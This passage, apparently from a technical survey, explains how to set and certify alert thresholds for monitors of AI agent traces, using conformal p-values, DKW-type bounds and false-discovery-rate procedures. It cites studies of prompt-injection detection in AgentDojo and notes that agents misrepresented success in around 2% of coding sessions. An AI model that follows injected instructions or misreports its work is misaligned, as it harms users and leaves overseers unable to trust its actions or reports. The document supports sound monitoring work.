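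Some harm is visible only in a unit larger than a trace. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, simulated a group of up to 10,000 clients that together map out a web service, although each client makes only a few ordinary requests. The alarm unit was a whole stream of traffic. They fitted their detectors on 72 streams and took the highest score in each of 299 separate benign streams. They then set each detector's threshold at the third largest of these maxima, for an average FPR of 3/300, or 1%. By the Beta calculation, one calibration set in twenty would give an FPR above 2.1%. With 299 streams, the smallest number that allows 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%, they could have had that stronger guarantee by using the largest maximum instead of the third largest.

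On 160 benign test streams, the detectors reported in detail raised between zero and two false alarms each, a rate of 0 to 1.25%. This is consistent with the target but is weak evidence that the detectors meet it, because a detector with a true FPR of 2% would still raise two or fewer false alarms in more than a third of such tests. In a separate analysis with far fewer calibration streams, two detectors had FPRs of 1.8% and 4.5%. The guarantee also assumes that all streams last about equally long. The traffic came from scripts, which are more regular than real users.

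A larger unit leaves fewer units to calibrate on. If the team in the running example wanted one alert decision per week of traffic, its eight weeks of logs would contain only eight units. The team would need 19 benign weeks to hold the weekly FPR to 5% on average, and 59 weeks, more than a year, to hold it to 5% with 95% confidence.

### How calibrated thresholds have performed

Schirmer and colleagues tested thresholds of this kind on several types of language-model output. In one experiment, a model solved mathematics problems step by step while a second model estimated whether each step was correct. In others, a classifier looked for harmful content in single answers or in conversations where people tried to get the model to produce it. The same threshold applied at every step of a sequence, and an alert at any step of a sequence without errors or harmful content counted as a false alarm.

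The false alarm rates met the targets for both guarantees. The average guarantee allowed a lower alert threshold, so monitors using it caught more bad sequences. Both rules also raised alerts earlier than a more complicated method that accumulates evidence over the sequence, though that method sometimes caught more in the end. Detection depended mainly on the score. Monitors using a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers, while those using a general-purpose safety classifier caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. The conditions favoured the guarantees because the calibration and test data came from the same datasets.

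*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration on separate data with ordinary tuning. Three language models scored emails for signs of phishing or spam, and the goal was to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. One set of thresholds came from a validation set, and the other came from conformal p-values based on 2,000 legitimate emails set aside for calibration. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the validation threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails and the conformal threshold flagged 0.8%. The conformal threshold also caught fewer of the phishing and spam emails, 87.5% compared with 93.8%.

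The separate data may explain little of this improvement. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a measured rate of 1% would have a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, and chance could not plausibly turn 1% into 4%. Ties are a likelier cause, because Claude used only 11 different scores and many emails shared each one. A threshold placed at a shared score can flag either all the emails with that score or none of them. The conformal rule flags them only if they all fit within the target. For BERT, an older and smaller model with 1,176 different scores, the two methods gave similar FPRs of 0.8% and 0.6%.

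A valid threshold can miss many bad cases when the monitor gives only a few different scores. GPT-4o used ten different scores in the same experiment, and none gave a threshold near the 1% target. The validation threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails and caught 88.7% of bad ones, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.1% and caught 56.4%. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomised runs of GPT-4o, the number of different scores rose to 105, and the conformal threshold flagged 0.5% of legitimate emails and caught 73.2% of bad ones. A monitor that grades traces on a short scale has the same limitation. OpenAI's five severity levels, for instance, allow only four places for a threshold.

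In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into an extreme form of the problem. Their monitors follow an agent's work step by step and warn if the task seems about to fail, so a false alarm is a warning on a run that succeeds. They set each threshold using the highest score from each successful calibration run, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. Their main monitor is a neural network with a continuous score, but they also trained simpler monitors that move between at most 64 states, each with a fixed risk score. Of 48 training runs of the simpler type, 25 produced a monitor that raised no alert on any test run. So many successful calibration runs had reached the riskiest state that a threshold low enough to flag it would have exceeded the 10% limit.

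The simpler monitors did not fail in general, since with 16 states, on a benchmark of customer-service dialogues, they caught 84% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%. But the silent monitors show why a low false alarm rate should never be reported without the catch rate. Huang and colleagues also found that a rounding error can undermine the guarantee when scores are tied. They had meant to place each threshold a tiny step above the tied score, but their original code rounded the step away. Several monitors then flagged the tied runs, so they seemed both more sensitive and more prone to false alarms than they should have been.

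Gao's results are the clearest example of a calibrated threshold that failed. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and worked through tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results of the agent's tools. A probe read the model's internal state just after such a result arrived and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case. Gao calibrated on 100 benign units and set the threshold at the fifth largest of their maximum scores. The Beta bound then gave 95% confidence that the FPR was at most 8.9%, below the target of 10%.

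On 75 test cases the probe's FPR was 18.7%, and two other monitors reached 20.0%. Gao calculates only a 0.0017 probability of the probe having so many false alarms if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. An unlucky calibration set is therefore a poor explanation. The test cases must have differed from the calibration cases, or the cases were less independent than the bound assumes, which is possible because several of them can share a user's task. The calibration scores could not have revealed the failure, so finding it required the separate test set. The same procedure worked in two other settings, where monitors based on the model's internal state had FPRs of 2.0% and 8.7% against the same 10% target.

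### What the split costs

The team cannot use traces in the calibration logs for tuning. In the running example, one of the eight weeks is more than enough for calibration at a 1% target, while a target of 1 in 50,000 takes three. Harmful traces are scarcer than benign ones, but the threshold depends only on benign traces. The team can therefore tune on all the harmful traces it already knows about, including those that employees reported or testers created on purpose. It still can't tune on the unlabelled harmful traces in the calibration weeks, about five a week.

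The greater difficulty is that the logs stay separate only as long as nobody tunes on them. The reviewers who read the 500 highest-scoring benign traces in the eighth week will notice patterns. Perhaps 60 of them are routine database migrations, and somebody edits the prompt so that migrations score lower. The edit may well improve the monitor, but it also fits the monitor to those particular traces, so the eighth week is now part of the tuning logs. A new threshold set on that week would probably be too low. After any change to the scoring model, Bista and colleagues require freezing the new version, collecting new legitimate examples, scoring them and working out the ranks again. At 50,000 traces a week, the team can do this with about 500 reviews each time, but it isn't feasible for a team that needs 59 weeks of traffic for one calibration set.

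Comparing several monitors on the calibration logs also makes those logs less reliable for setting the threshold. Suppose the team calibrates 16 equally good prompts on the same week of logs and keeps the one that catches the most known harmful traces. By chance, some thresholds will be too low, and those prompts will catch more, so the choice favours prompts with a high FPR. With 49,999 benign traces and independent errors, the chosen prompt's FPR would be at most about 1.08% on average, which is tolerable. With 399 benign traces, it could be about 2%. The team can avoid this by choosing a prompt on the tuning logs and calibrating only that one.

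Gao guarded against such choices by using the test data only once and by recording a digital fingerprint of every threshold before the test, so that any later change would show. A safety team could do the same with its frozen prompt and chosen rank. The team must record the rank because the Beta bound applies to a rank fixed in advance. A team that picks its threshold after looking at the calibration scores needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once.

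## Bounds that hold for every threshold at once

Teams tend to choose a threshold by trying several on the calibration scores and counting the alerts each one produces. A bound on the FPR that holds for every threshold at once also holds for the one they choose, regardless of how they chose it or how many they tried.

This protects the choice of threshold but not the choice of score. Suppose for now that the team fixed the monitor's score before it looked at its eight weeks of logs, and that all 400,000 traces are benign and independent. (The 40 or so harmful traces matter only at very strict thresholds, where reviewers would first have to remove them.)

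### One margin for the whole range

Write A(t) for the share of n benign traces that score above threshold t, and FPR(t) for the true false positive rate there. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

FPR(t) ≤ A(t) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) for every t.

A bound that holds for infinitely many thresholds is only slightly looser than a bound for one, because neighbouring thresholds flag almost the same traces and so have almost the same error. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. Massart's proof did not cover large values of δ. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) covers them for the one-sided form used here.

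For 400,000 traces and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.19 percentage points. If the team flags the top 1% of its logs, it can be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 1.19%, or about 597 false alarms a week instead of 500. To be equally confident that the FPR is at most 1%, it would have to raise the threshold until only 0.81% of the logs exceeded it. Most teams could accept either the extra false alarms or the higher threshold.

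The same margin is too wide to be useful at a target of 1 in 50,000. Even if the team put its threshold above every score in the logs, the inequality would only show that the FPR is at most 0.19%, which allows about 97 false alarms a week instead of the one the team wanted. To shrink the margin to 1 in 50,000, the team would need 3.7 billion traces, or more than 1,400 years of logs.

### Margins that shrink in the tail

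The DKW margin is the same at every threshold, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the score distribution, where the uncertainty is greatest. If a threshold has a true FPR of q, the share of n benign traces above it has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). With 400,000 traces, this is 0.079 percentage points when q is one half, 0.016 when q is 1%, and 0.0007 when q is 1 in 50,000. A monitor's threshold always lies in the upper tail, so the team needs a bound that is tight there, even if it is loose elsewhere.

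Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, proved that the margin can shrink in proportion to this standard deviation at all but the most extreme thresholds. Covering all these thresholds at once adds a factor that grows with log log n. They showed that this factor is unavoidable, but its effect is small, since log log n is only about 2.6 for 400,000 traces. Their result leaves the constants unspecified, so a team can't calculate a threshold from it, but Reeve gives a version with explicit constants.

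Bates and colleagues start from the fact behind the Beta bound, that the FPR at the r-th largest of n benign scores behaves like the r-th smallest of n uniform draws. They look for a list of limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the r-th smallest draw is at most b_r for every r. Any such list bounds the FPR at every threshold. The DKW inequality gives one list, in which b_r is r/n plus a constant, but other lists have much lower limits at the small ranks that matter for alerts.

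One such list of limits comes from a generalisation of the Simes inequality, an older result on testing many hypotheses. Its limit for the highest score is about 2 log(1/δ)/n, so it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. A second list comes from a large-sample approximation and is tighter at moderate ranks, but it does not guarantee the stated confidence for a finite n. A third takes the lower of these two limits at each rank and uses simulated uniform draws to adjust the approximation until the whole list has the required confidence.

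For 400,000 benign traces and 95% confidence, the formulas give these upper bounds on the FPR:

| Method | Threshold at the 4,000th largest score | Threshold at the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| Beta bound, for one preset rank only | 1.03% | 1 in 134,000 |
| DKW inequality | 1.19% | 1 in 517 |
| Reeve's tail version | 1.07% | 1 in 29,000 |
| Simes list | 1.39% | 1 in 67,000 |
| Large-sample list (approximate) | 1.06% | 1 in 88,000 |

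The Simes list gives a looser bound than the DKW inequality at the 1% threshold, but a bound more than a hundred times tighter at the highest thresholds. With the Simes list, the team can certify an FPR of 1 in 50,000 at the second-highest benign score. A team that had committed to a rank in advance could have used the fourth-highest, so at this target, keeping the freedom to choose means setting the threshold two ranks higher. At the 1% threshold, that freedom loosens the bound very little if the team uses a list suited to that region.

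### P-values that hold for the team's own calibration set

The same limits can correct the conformal p-value, which is valid only on average over calibration sets. An ordinary conformal p-value equals r/(n + 1) for some rank r. Bates and colleagues replace it with b_r, which they call a calibration-conditional p-value. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, a new benign trace then has probability at most t of getting a p-value of t or less, for every t at once. With 1,000 calibration traces and 90% confidence, the Simes list raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The DKW inequality would raise that smallest p-value to about 0.04, making it hard to flag anything.

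The difference matters most when a team combines many p-values. For example, a team might use Fisher's method to test whether a batch of traces contains anything harmful. This method multiplies the p-values and raises an alarm if the product is unusually small. Every p-value depends on the same calibration set, so if that set happens to have low scores, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch contains three times as many traces as the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has an average rate of 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. In their simulations of entirely benign batches, Fisher's method stayed valid with the adjusted p-values.

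They also simulated 100 practitioners, each with their own 1,000 calibration points and 100 test sets in which 10% of the points were outliers. Each practitioner used a standard procedure for controlling the FDR, with a target of 10%, to choose which points to flag. With ordinary p-values, the average FDR across practitioners was on target, but too many practitioners exceeded the target. With the adjusted p-values, at least 90% of practitioners stayed within it, as intended.

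On real data, the number of extra outliers missed because of the adjustment varied a great deal. Bates and colleagues used a target FDR of 20%. With ordinary p-values, one calibration set in ten gave an FDR above 26.6% on a dataset of handwritten digits. The adjustment reduced this figure to 17.3%, but the share of outliers caught fell from 42% to 10%. On credit card fraud, the share caught fell from 68% to 61%, and on a space shuttle dataset it hardly changed from 98%. The adjustment seems to miss few extra outliers when the score separates outliers well and many when it does not.

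### Bounding the share of alerts that are false

A team may instead want to bound the FDP, and to choose its threshold by looking at how many alerts it gets. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, give a bound for this case. Suppose m new traces arrive and R(t) of them have a conformal p-value of t or less. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

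FDP(t) ≤ m × G(t) / R(t) for every t with at least one alert.

The team can count R(t), so only the number of false alarms is unknown. At every t, m × G(t) is an upper limit on that number. G depends only on m, n (the number of calibration traces), the confidence level and a choice of shape.

Song and colleagues find G by simulation. If the benign scores are exchangeable and have no ties, their ranks have the same known joint distribution for any monitor. The simulation can therefore draw n + m uniform random numbers, treat the first n as calibration scores and the rest as new scores, and record how many new scores fall below each p-value. After many repetitions, it sets G to a curve high enough to cover the required share of the simulated counts. The guarantee is exact even with only 100 repetitions, and more repetitions make the curve less conservative. The curve's shape determines where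 it is tight, so a team that flags only small p-values should choose a shape that is tight there.

This limit treats all m traces as benign. Song and colleagues tighten it by noting that when a looser threshold adds ten alerts, it can add at most ten false ones. They also use the data to estimate an upper limit on the number of benign traces, though that estimate would hardly help a team whose traces are 99.99% benign.

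In the running example, suppose the team has 400,000 benign calibration traces and applies the bound to one new week. At the 1% threshold, it gets about 504 alerts and should expect about 500 false ones, give or take 24. Any valid upper limit on the number of false alarms is therefore above 504, and the bound on the FDP is 100%. The bound can be much tighter at a threshold equal to the highest calibration score, because the chance that two or more of the week's benign traces exceed that score is only about 1.2%. A suitably shaped curve can therefore limit the false alarms there to one. If four traces exceeded that score, the team could be 95% confident that at most a quarter of those alerts were false.

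The bound is also informative at looser thresholds when harmful traces are common. In the earlier example, where 2% of traces were harmful and 38% of alerts were false, the bound would be roughly 570 false alarms out of 1,290 alerts, so the team could report an FDP of at most about 45%.

In experiments with a confidence level of 90%, the bound stayed above the true FDP at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs on simulated outliers and in 92 of 100 runs on a drug-discovery dataset. It was also tighter than an earlier DKW-type bound in all the outlier settings that Song and colleagues tried. They then simulated an analyst who starts with a target FDR of 5% and raises it in steps of 5 points until at least 5% of the candidates pass. The final target understated the true FDP, but the simultaneous bound did not. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be well above the true FDP at the one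 the analyst finally uses.

### A short list of candidate thresholds

A team usually needs a guarantee only for the thresholds it is considering, which may be 20 values from 0.80 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and for a fixed target FPR, α. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses hypothesis tests for this case. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that its FPR is above α. The p-value is the probability that a monitor with an FPR of exactly α would flag no more benign calibration traces than the monitor flagged at the candidate threshold. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate's FPR is at or below α.

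The simplest way to account for testing N candidate thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which accepts a candidate only if its p-value is at most δ/N. The chance of accepting any bad candidate is then at most δ. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 95% confidence and 400,000 benign traces, a single candidate chosen in advance passes if it flags at most 3,896 traces. With 20 candidates, the limit falls to about 3,824, compared with 3,225 under the DKW inequality.

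Testing in a fixed order avoids even this penalty. The team starts with the strictest threshold, tests each candidate at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has a probability of at most δ. The limit therefore remains 3,896 however many candidates there are. The difference matters more at a target of 1 in 50,000, where a candidate may flag three benign traces under the fixed order but none under a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates.

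The team can then use the same data to choose any of the accepted thresholds, for example the one that catches the most known harmful traces. But it has to fix the target, the candidates and their order without looking at the calibration logs. If it later wants a target of 0.5% instead of 1%, it needs a bound that covers both.

Badly placed candidate thresholds can also leave the team with few useful options. Angelopoulos and colleagues had an outlier detector whose scores all lay between 0.890 and 0.899. Only nine of their 1,000 evenly spaced candidates fell in the useful range, so they rescaled the scores by hand. A safety team could avoid this problem by using its tuning logs to place the candidates.

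In their experiments, these tests generally worked better than a bound covering all settings at once. In one simulation with 5,000 data points, 1,000 candidates and a target error rate of 20%, both Bonferroni and fixed-order testing found acceptable settings, while the uniform bound found none. They attribute this to the uniform bound solving a harder problem than the user needs to solve. However, the comparison used a general-purpose uniform bound, so it provides little evidence about the rank-based lists for an FPR in the tail.

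### Rules with several tuned parts

Many monitors have more than one threshold. A team might run separate scores for data theft, sabotage and deception, and raise an alert if any of them passes its own threshold. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) uses a version of the DKW inequality for this situation, which Naaman proved in 2021. With K scores, the chance that the error exceeds ε for any combination of thresholds is at most

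K(n + 1) × exp(−2nε²).

For 400,000 traces and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.46 percentage points with two thresholds and 0.48 with ten. The margin more than doubles when a second threshold is added, but adding more after that hardly changes it. Like the original inequality, this version has the same margin at every threshold, so it is no use for a false alarm rate of 1 in 50,000.

The team can instead list the threshold combinations it will consider. Three thresholds with 1,000 possible values each give a billion combinations. After a Bonferroni correction for all of them, the team can still certify an FPR of 1% for any combination that flags at most 0.90% of its logs. To certify an FPR of 1 in 50,000, the team can list at most 149 combinations, because with a longer list even a combination that flags none of 400,000 benign traces would fail the test.

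A fixed order is harder to find with several thresholds, because their combinations can't all be ranked from strict to lenient. Angelopoulos and colleagues use methods that pass the error allowance from each accepted combination of thresholds to its neighbours. They tested these methods on an image classifier with one threshold for rejecting outliers and another for the set of labels it reported, both tuned on 8,000 images. They allowed a 10% chance of exceeding either error target, and one of their methods exceeded a target in almost exactly 10% of repetitions.

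The margin grows much faster when the score is also adjustable. In *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, Bartl and Mendelson (2023) study bounds that hold for every threshold and every score in a family. The margin then depends on how rich the family is. For a linear probe with d adjustable weights and n traces, standard results give a margin of around √(d/n). A probe with 4,000 weights and 400,000 traces would have a margin of about 10 percentage points, which is far too large for a target of 1%.

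Prompts are easier to count. If a prompt has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible prompts, and the team could in principle put them all on its list. It could then certify an FPR of 1% for any prompt it chose, as long as that prompt flagged no more than about 0.36% of the benign logs. This limit gets stricter as prompts get longer. Beyond about 370 tokens, even a prompt that flagged nothing in 400,000 traces could not be certified at 1%, and a detailed monitoring prompt can easily be longer than that.

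A bound for a single fixed score therefore does not apply when the team trained or tuned that score on the same traces. A probe that had memorised the 400,000 benign traces might give each a score of zero. The DKW inequality would then seem to limit its FPR to at most 0.19% at any threshold above zero, although the probe might flag half of all new benign traces. Song and colleagues allow a score learned from the calibration and test data only if the benign scores in the two sets remain exchangeable. Tuning a monitor on old logs and then running it on new ones breaks that condition.

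A team that tunes its score still needs separate calibration logs, but it no longer has to choose the threshold's rank before looking at them. With one week of about 50,000 benign traces and the threshold at the 500th largest score, the Beta bound for a preset rank is 1.07%, and the large-sample list gives about 1.15% for a rank chosen after looking. The higher bound allows for about 40 more false alarms a week.

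## False discovery rate control for a batch of alerts

A team can also start from the share of false alerts it is willing to accept, say 20%, and use a procedure to set the cut-off. For a batch of traces, such as one week's, the standard choice is the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, published in 1995. It bounds the FDR, the average of the FDP over many batches. The team has to wait for the whole batch before raising any alert.

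### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Suppose a batch has m traces, each with a p-value, and the target FDR is α. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. It then flags the k traces with the smallest p-values. If no k meets this condition, it flags nothing.

With ten traces and a target of 20%, the limits rise in steps of 0.02:

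| Rank k | p-value | Limit αk/m | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.10 | No |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.12 | No |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.14 | No |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.16 | No |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.18 | No |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.20 | No |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the team flags the first four traces, including the one at 0.047, even though it is above its own limit.

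The limits come from an estimate of the FDP at each cut-off. If all ten traces were benign, about 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 of them would have a p-value of 0.08 or less. Four traces do, so the estimated FDP at that cut-off is 0.8/4, or 20%. BH picks the largest cut-off at which this estimate is no higher than the target.

The cut-off therefore comes from the same p-values that the team is judging. This is legitimate because the proof covers the choice of cut-off as well as the alerts. Take one benign trace, and suppose for now that the p-values are independent. Replace its p-value with zero and let K be the number of traces that BH would then flag. K does not depend on the trace's real p-value. If BH flags the trace with its real p-value, it also flags K traces in total, so this false alarm adds 1/K to the FDP. That happens only if the p-value is at most αK/m, which has a probability of at most αK/m.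 On average, the trace therefore adds at most

(αK/m) × (1/K) = α/m

to the FDP. The batch contains at most m benign traces, so the FDR is at most α. More precisely, it is at most α times the share of traces that are benign.

Whether BH flags a trace therefore depends on the rest of the batch. In the table, the trace at 0.071 would raise no alert if the other nine p-values were all above 0.2. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026), a study of how much conformal anomaly detection can find, measured this effect in a simulation that kept one anomaly and its p-value fixed and changed the rest of the batch. BH flagged the anomaly 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. In the larger batch, the figure rose to 69.9% when nine of the other 249 items were also anomalies. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell from the traces alone why the monitor flagged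 one trace and not a similar one last week.

### One calibration set for the whole batch

Conformal p-values are not independent, because they share one calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two benign traces have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration traces.

They also prove a stronger property called positive regression dependence. Roughly, if a benign trace has a higher p-value, the other p-values are also more likely to be high. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that BH still controls the FDR under this kind of dependence, so a team can safely use BH with conformal p-values. A rough intuition is that positive dependence makes false alarms cluster. An unlucky calibration set may produce many false alarms in one batch, but that batch's FDP can't exceed 100%, and other calibration sets produce fewer false alarms than average.

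Fisher's method for testing a batch has no such cap, because it adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. Each pair of traces has a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but together the pairs multiply the variance of the sum by about 1 + m/n. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the standard deviation doubles. A cut-off meant to be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean is then only 0.82 above it, so the false alarm rate rises from 5% to the 20.5% given in the last section. With one week of calibration logs and one week of new traces, the rate would be about 12%. Bates and colleagues correct the test by dividing the sum's distance from its mean by √(1 + m/n) before comparing it with the usual cut-off.

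### How many calibration traces rare harm requires

In the running example, a week has 50,000 traces, of which about five are harmful. To flag five traces at an FDR of 20%, BH needs five p-values at or below

0.2 × 5/50,000 = 0.00002.

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the team needs at least 49,999 benign calibration traces, about one week's worth. Even then, all five harmful traces have to score above every calibration trace. If only four do, the BH limit for them is 0.000016 and BH flags nothing, unless a benign trace also scores above every calibration trace. To be able to flag a single harmful trace on its own, the team would need 249,999 calibration traces, or five of its eight weeks.

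In general, if a batch contains h harmful traces, they can trigger alerts without help from benign ones only if

n + 1 ≥ m/(αh).

Larger batches don't reduce this requirement, because h grows in proportion to m. Eight weeks of traces containing 40 harmful ones would need the same 49,999 calibration traces.

Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated the chance that BH finds the anomalies when there are fewer than this minimum and the score separates them perfectly from normal items. With 1,000 calibration items, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%, BH always finds the anomalies if there are ten. If there are only five, it has a 3.1% chance of finding them, because five normal items also have to score above the whole calibration set. For the running example with 25,000 calibration traces, the same calculation gives about a 14% chance of finding the anomalies, and at least five false alarms would come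 with them. A better monitor could not raise these chances, because the calculation already assumes perfect separation.

Adding a few more calibration items may not help either. With five anomalies in a batch of 1,000, the chance of finding them falls from 36.3% with 1,750 calibration items to 33.3% with 1,998, then jumps to 100% with 1,999. Between jumps, BH needs the same number of normal items to outscore every calibration item, which becomes less likely as the calibration set grows.

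### When the monitor's score is the limit

With enough calibration data, the monitor itself can still be too weak. BH can be expected to find harmful traces in a large batch only if there is some threshold at which

catch rate / FPR ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π,

where π is the base rate. At a target of 20% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is 40,001. The monitor in the running example catches 80% of harmful traces at an FPR of 1%, which is a ratio of 80. It has to do about 500 times better at a stricter threshold.

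Whether the monitor reaches the required ratio depends on the extreme tail of its scores. If benign and harmful scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful traces at an FPR of 1% would reach that ratio only when its catch rate had fallen to about 7%. At that catch rate, the team would find one harmful trace every three weeks.

Common measures of a monitor's quality, such as AUROC, can hide this problem. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores that both had an AUROC of 0.9. They used 1,000 calibration items and batches of 1,000 items that each contained 50 anomalies, with a target FDR of 10%. BH found 49.5% of the anomalies with one score and 0.02% with the other. Knowing the exact distribution of normal scores would have raised these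 figures to only 52.3% and 0.1%. A safety team should therefore compare monitors by their catch rates at the very low FPRs it will use.

The results also depend heavily on which calibration set is drawn. In another simulation, the score had an AUROC of 0.99 and each batch contained 20 anomalies among 1,000 items. BH found 43.1% of the anomalies on average, but it found less than about 10% with a tenth of the calibration sets and more than about 70% with another tenth. Hennhöfer and Preisach also tested three detectors on eight real datasets, and BH sometimes found few anomalies even when the calibration set was large enough.

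*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes nonconform, a package that turns a detector's scores into conformal p-values and applies BH. In the paper's example, with 1,000 calibration items and a target FDR of 20%, 18% of the alerts were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. The package can also calibrate a detector already in use, given a separate set of normal data, which would suit a team with a frozen monitor.

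Some of its options give up the exact guarantee. Several reuse the same data for fitting and calibration, and one replaces ranks with a smooth estimate of the score distribution. The smooth estimate can produce arbitrarily small p-values, which makes it attractive to a team that has 5,000 calibration traces and needs 50,000. But those p-values depend on how the estimate extends the tail beyond the highest observed score, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that neither the validity of the p-values nor FDR control is then guaranteed.

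### Harmful traces in the calibration set

The calculation for the running example assumed that all the calibration traces were benign. A raw week of logs contains about five harmful ones, which would hardly change a threshold set at the top 1% but would ruin this calculation.

Suppose the monitor ranks every harmful trace above every benign one, and the team calibrates on a raw week of 50,000 traces, five of them harmful. BH flags the five new harmful traces only if all five score above the five old ones. If every order of the ten is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 252, so even this perfect monitor would almost never raise an alert.

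The team can again fix this by reviewing the highest-scoring calibration traces and removing only the harmful ones. In experiments on real datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that this improved detection most when the target false alarm rate was low and the reference data contained few outliers. Both are true in the running example, where the cleaned week would have 49,995 benign traces, four short of the minimum, so the team would have to add a few from another week. Their theory covers the false alarm rate for a single trace, and does not by itself show that BH keeps its FDR guarantee on a partly cleaned set.

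### Learning the score from the traces under test

So far the team has fixed the monitor's score in advance. The team might do better by using the new traces to learn what this week's harmful behaviour looks like. Ordinary tuning on those traces would invalidate their p-values, but the p-values stay valid if the learning procedure treats the calibration traces and the new traces in exactly the same way.

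*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaDetect, which controls the false discovery rate using a trained classifier. To apply it, a monitoring team splits its benign logs into a training part and a calibration part. It mixes the calibration part with the new traces to form a pool, and trains a classifier to distinguish the training part from the pool. Harmful traces occur only in the pool, so the classifier tends to give them high scores. The team then computes a p-value for each new trace by comparing its score with those of the calibration traces, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to the p-values.

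The guarantee requires that shuffling the pool would not change the classifier. Training then cannot depend on which traces in the pool are new, so any overfitting affects benign new traces and calibration traces alike. Their scores remain exchangeable, and Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values still have the positive dependence that BH needs. An engineer who edits the monitor's prompt after reading this week's alerts knows which traces are new, so the edited prompt does not meet the condition.

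The team can still choose among several classifiers automatically. It sets up a mock problem, using part of the training data as the benign reference logs and the whole pool as the new traces, and picks the classifier that flags the most traces. Shuffling the pool would not change this choice either, so the FDR guarantee still holds.

In tests on six real datasets, where 10% of the new items were anomalies, every method kept its average FDP within the 10% FDR target. AdaDetect with a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, found 85% of credit card frauds, while the better of two detectors trained only on normal data found 39%. On handwritten digits, AdaDetect with an image classifier found 93% of the anomalies, while a similar network trained only on normal digits found 3%. The choice of classifier mattered a great deal, since AdaDetect with a random forest also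 found only 3% of the digit anomalies.

The running example is much less favourable to AdaDetect than these tests, in which the training part was four times the size of the batch and the calibration part was the same size as the batch. In the same proportions, the team would need five weeks of benign logs for each week it tests, and would have to retrain the classifier every week. Five harmful traces are also very few to learn from. According to Marandon and colleagues' theory, the classifier will do nearly as well as possible if the share of anomalies is well above √(V/m), where V measures how flexible the classifier is. Even for V = 1, that means well over 200 harmful traces a week. AdaDetect looks more useful for common misbehaviour, such as the severe misrepresentation of success that appeared in around 2% of real coding sessions.

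### Using all the benign logs at once

AdaDetect still splits the benign logs. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, remove the split by using every benign trace for both training and calibration. In the simplest version, the team trains one outlier detector on all the benign logs and new traces together, without labeling which are which. Shuffling the whole collection would not change the detector, so BH remains valid. This version needs only one model, but any harmful traces are part of its training data and may come to look normal.

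Alternatively, the team can train a separate model for each new trace. Each model has to treat its own trace and the benign logs alike, but it can use the rest of the batch in any way, for instance to choose the best type of model for that trace. In the running example, the team would have to train at least 50,000 models a week. BH also loses its guarantee, because p-values from different models need not be positively dependent. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the FDR exceeds its target.

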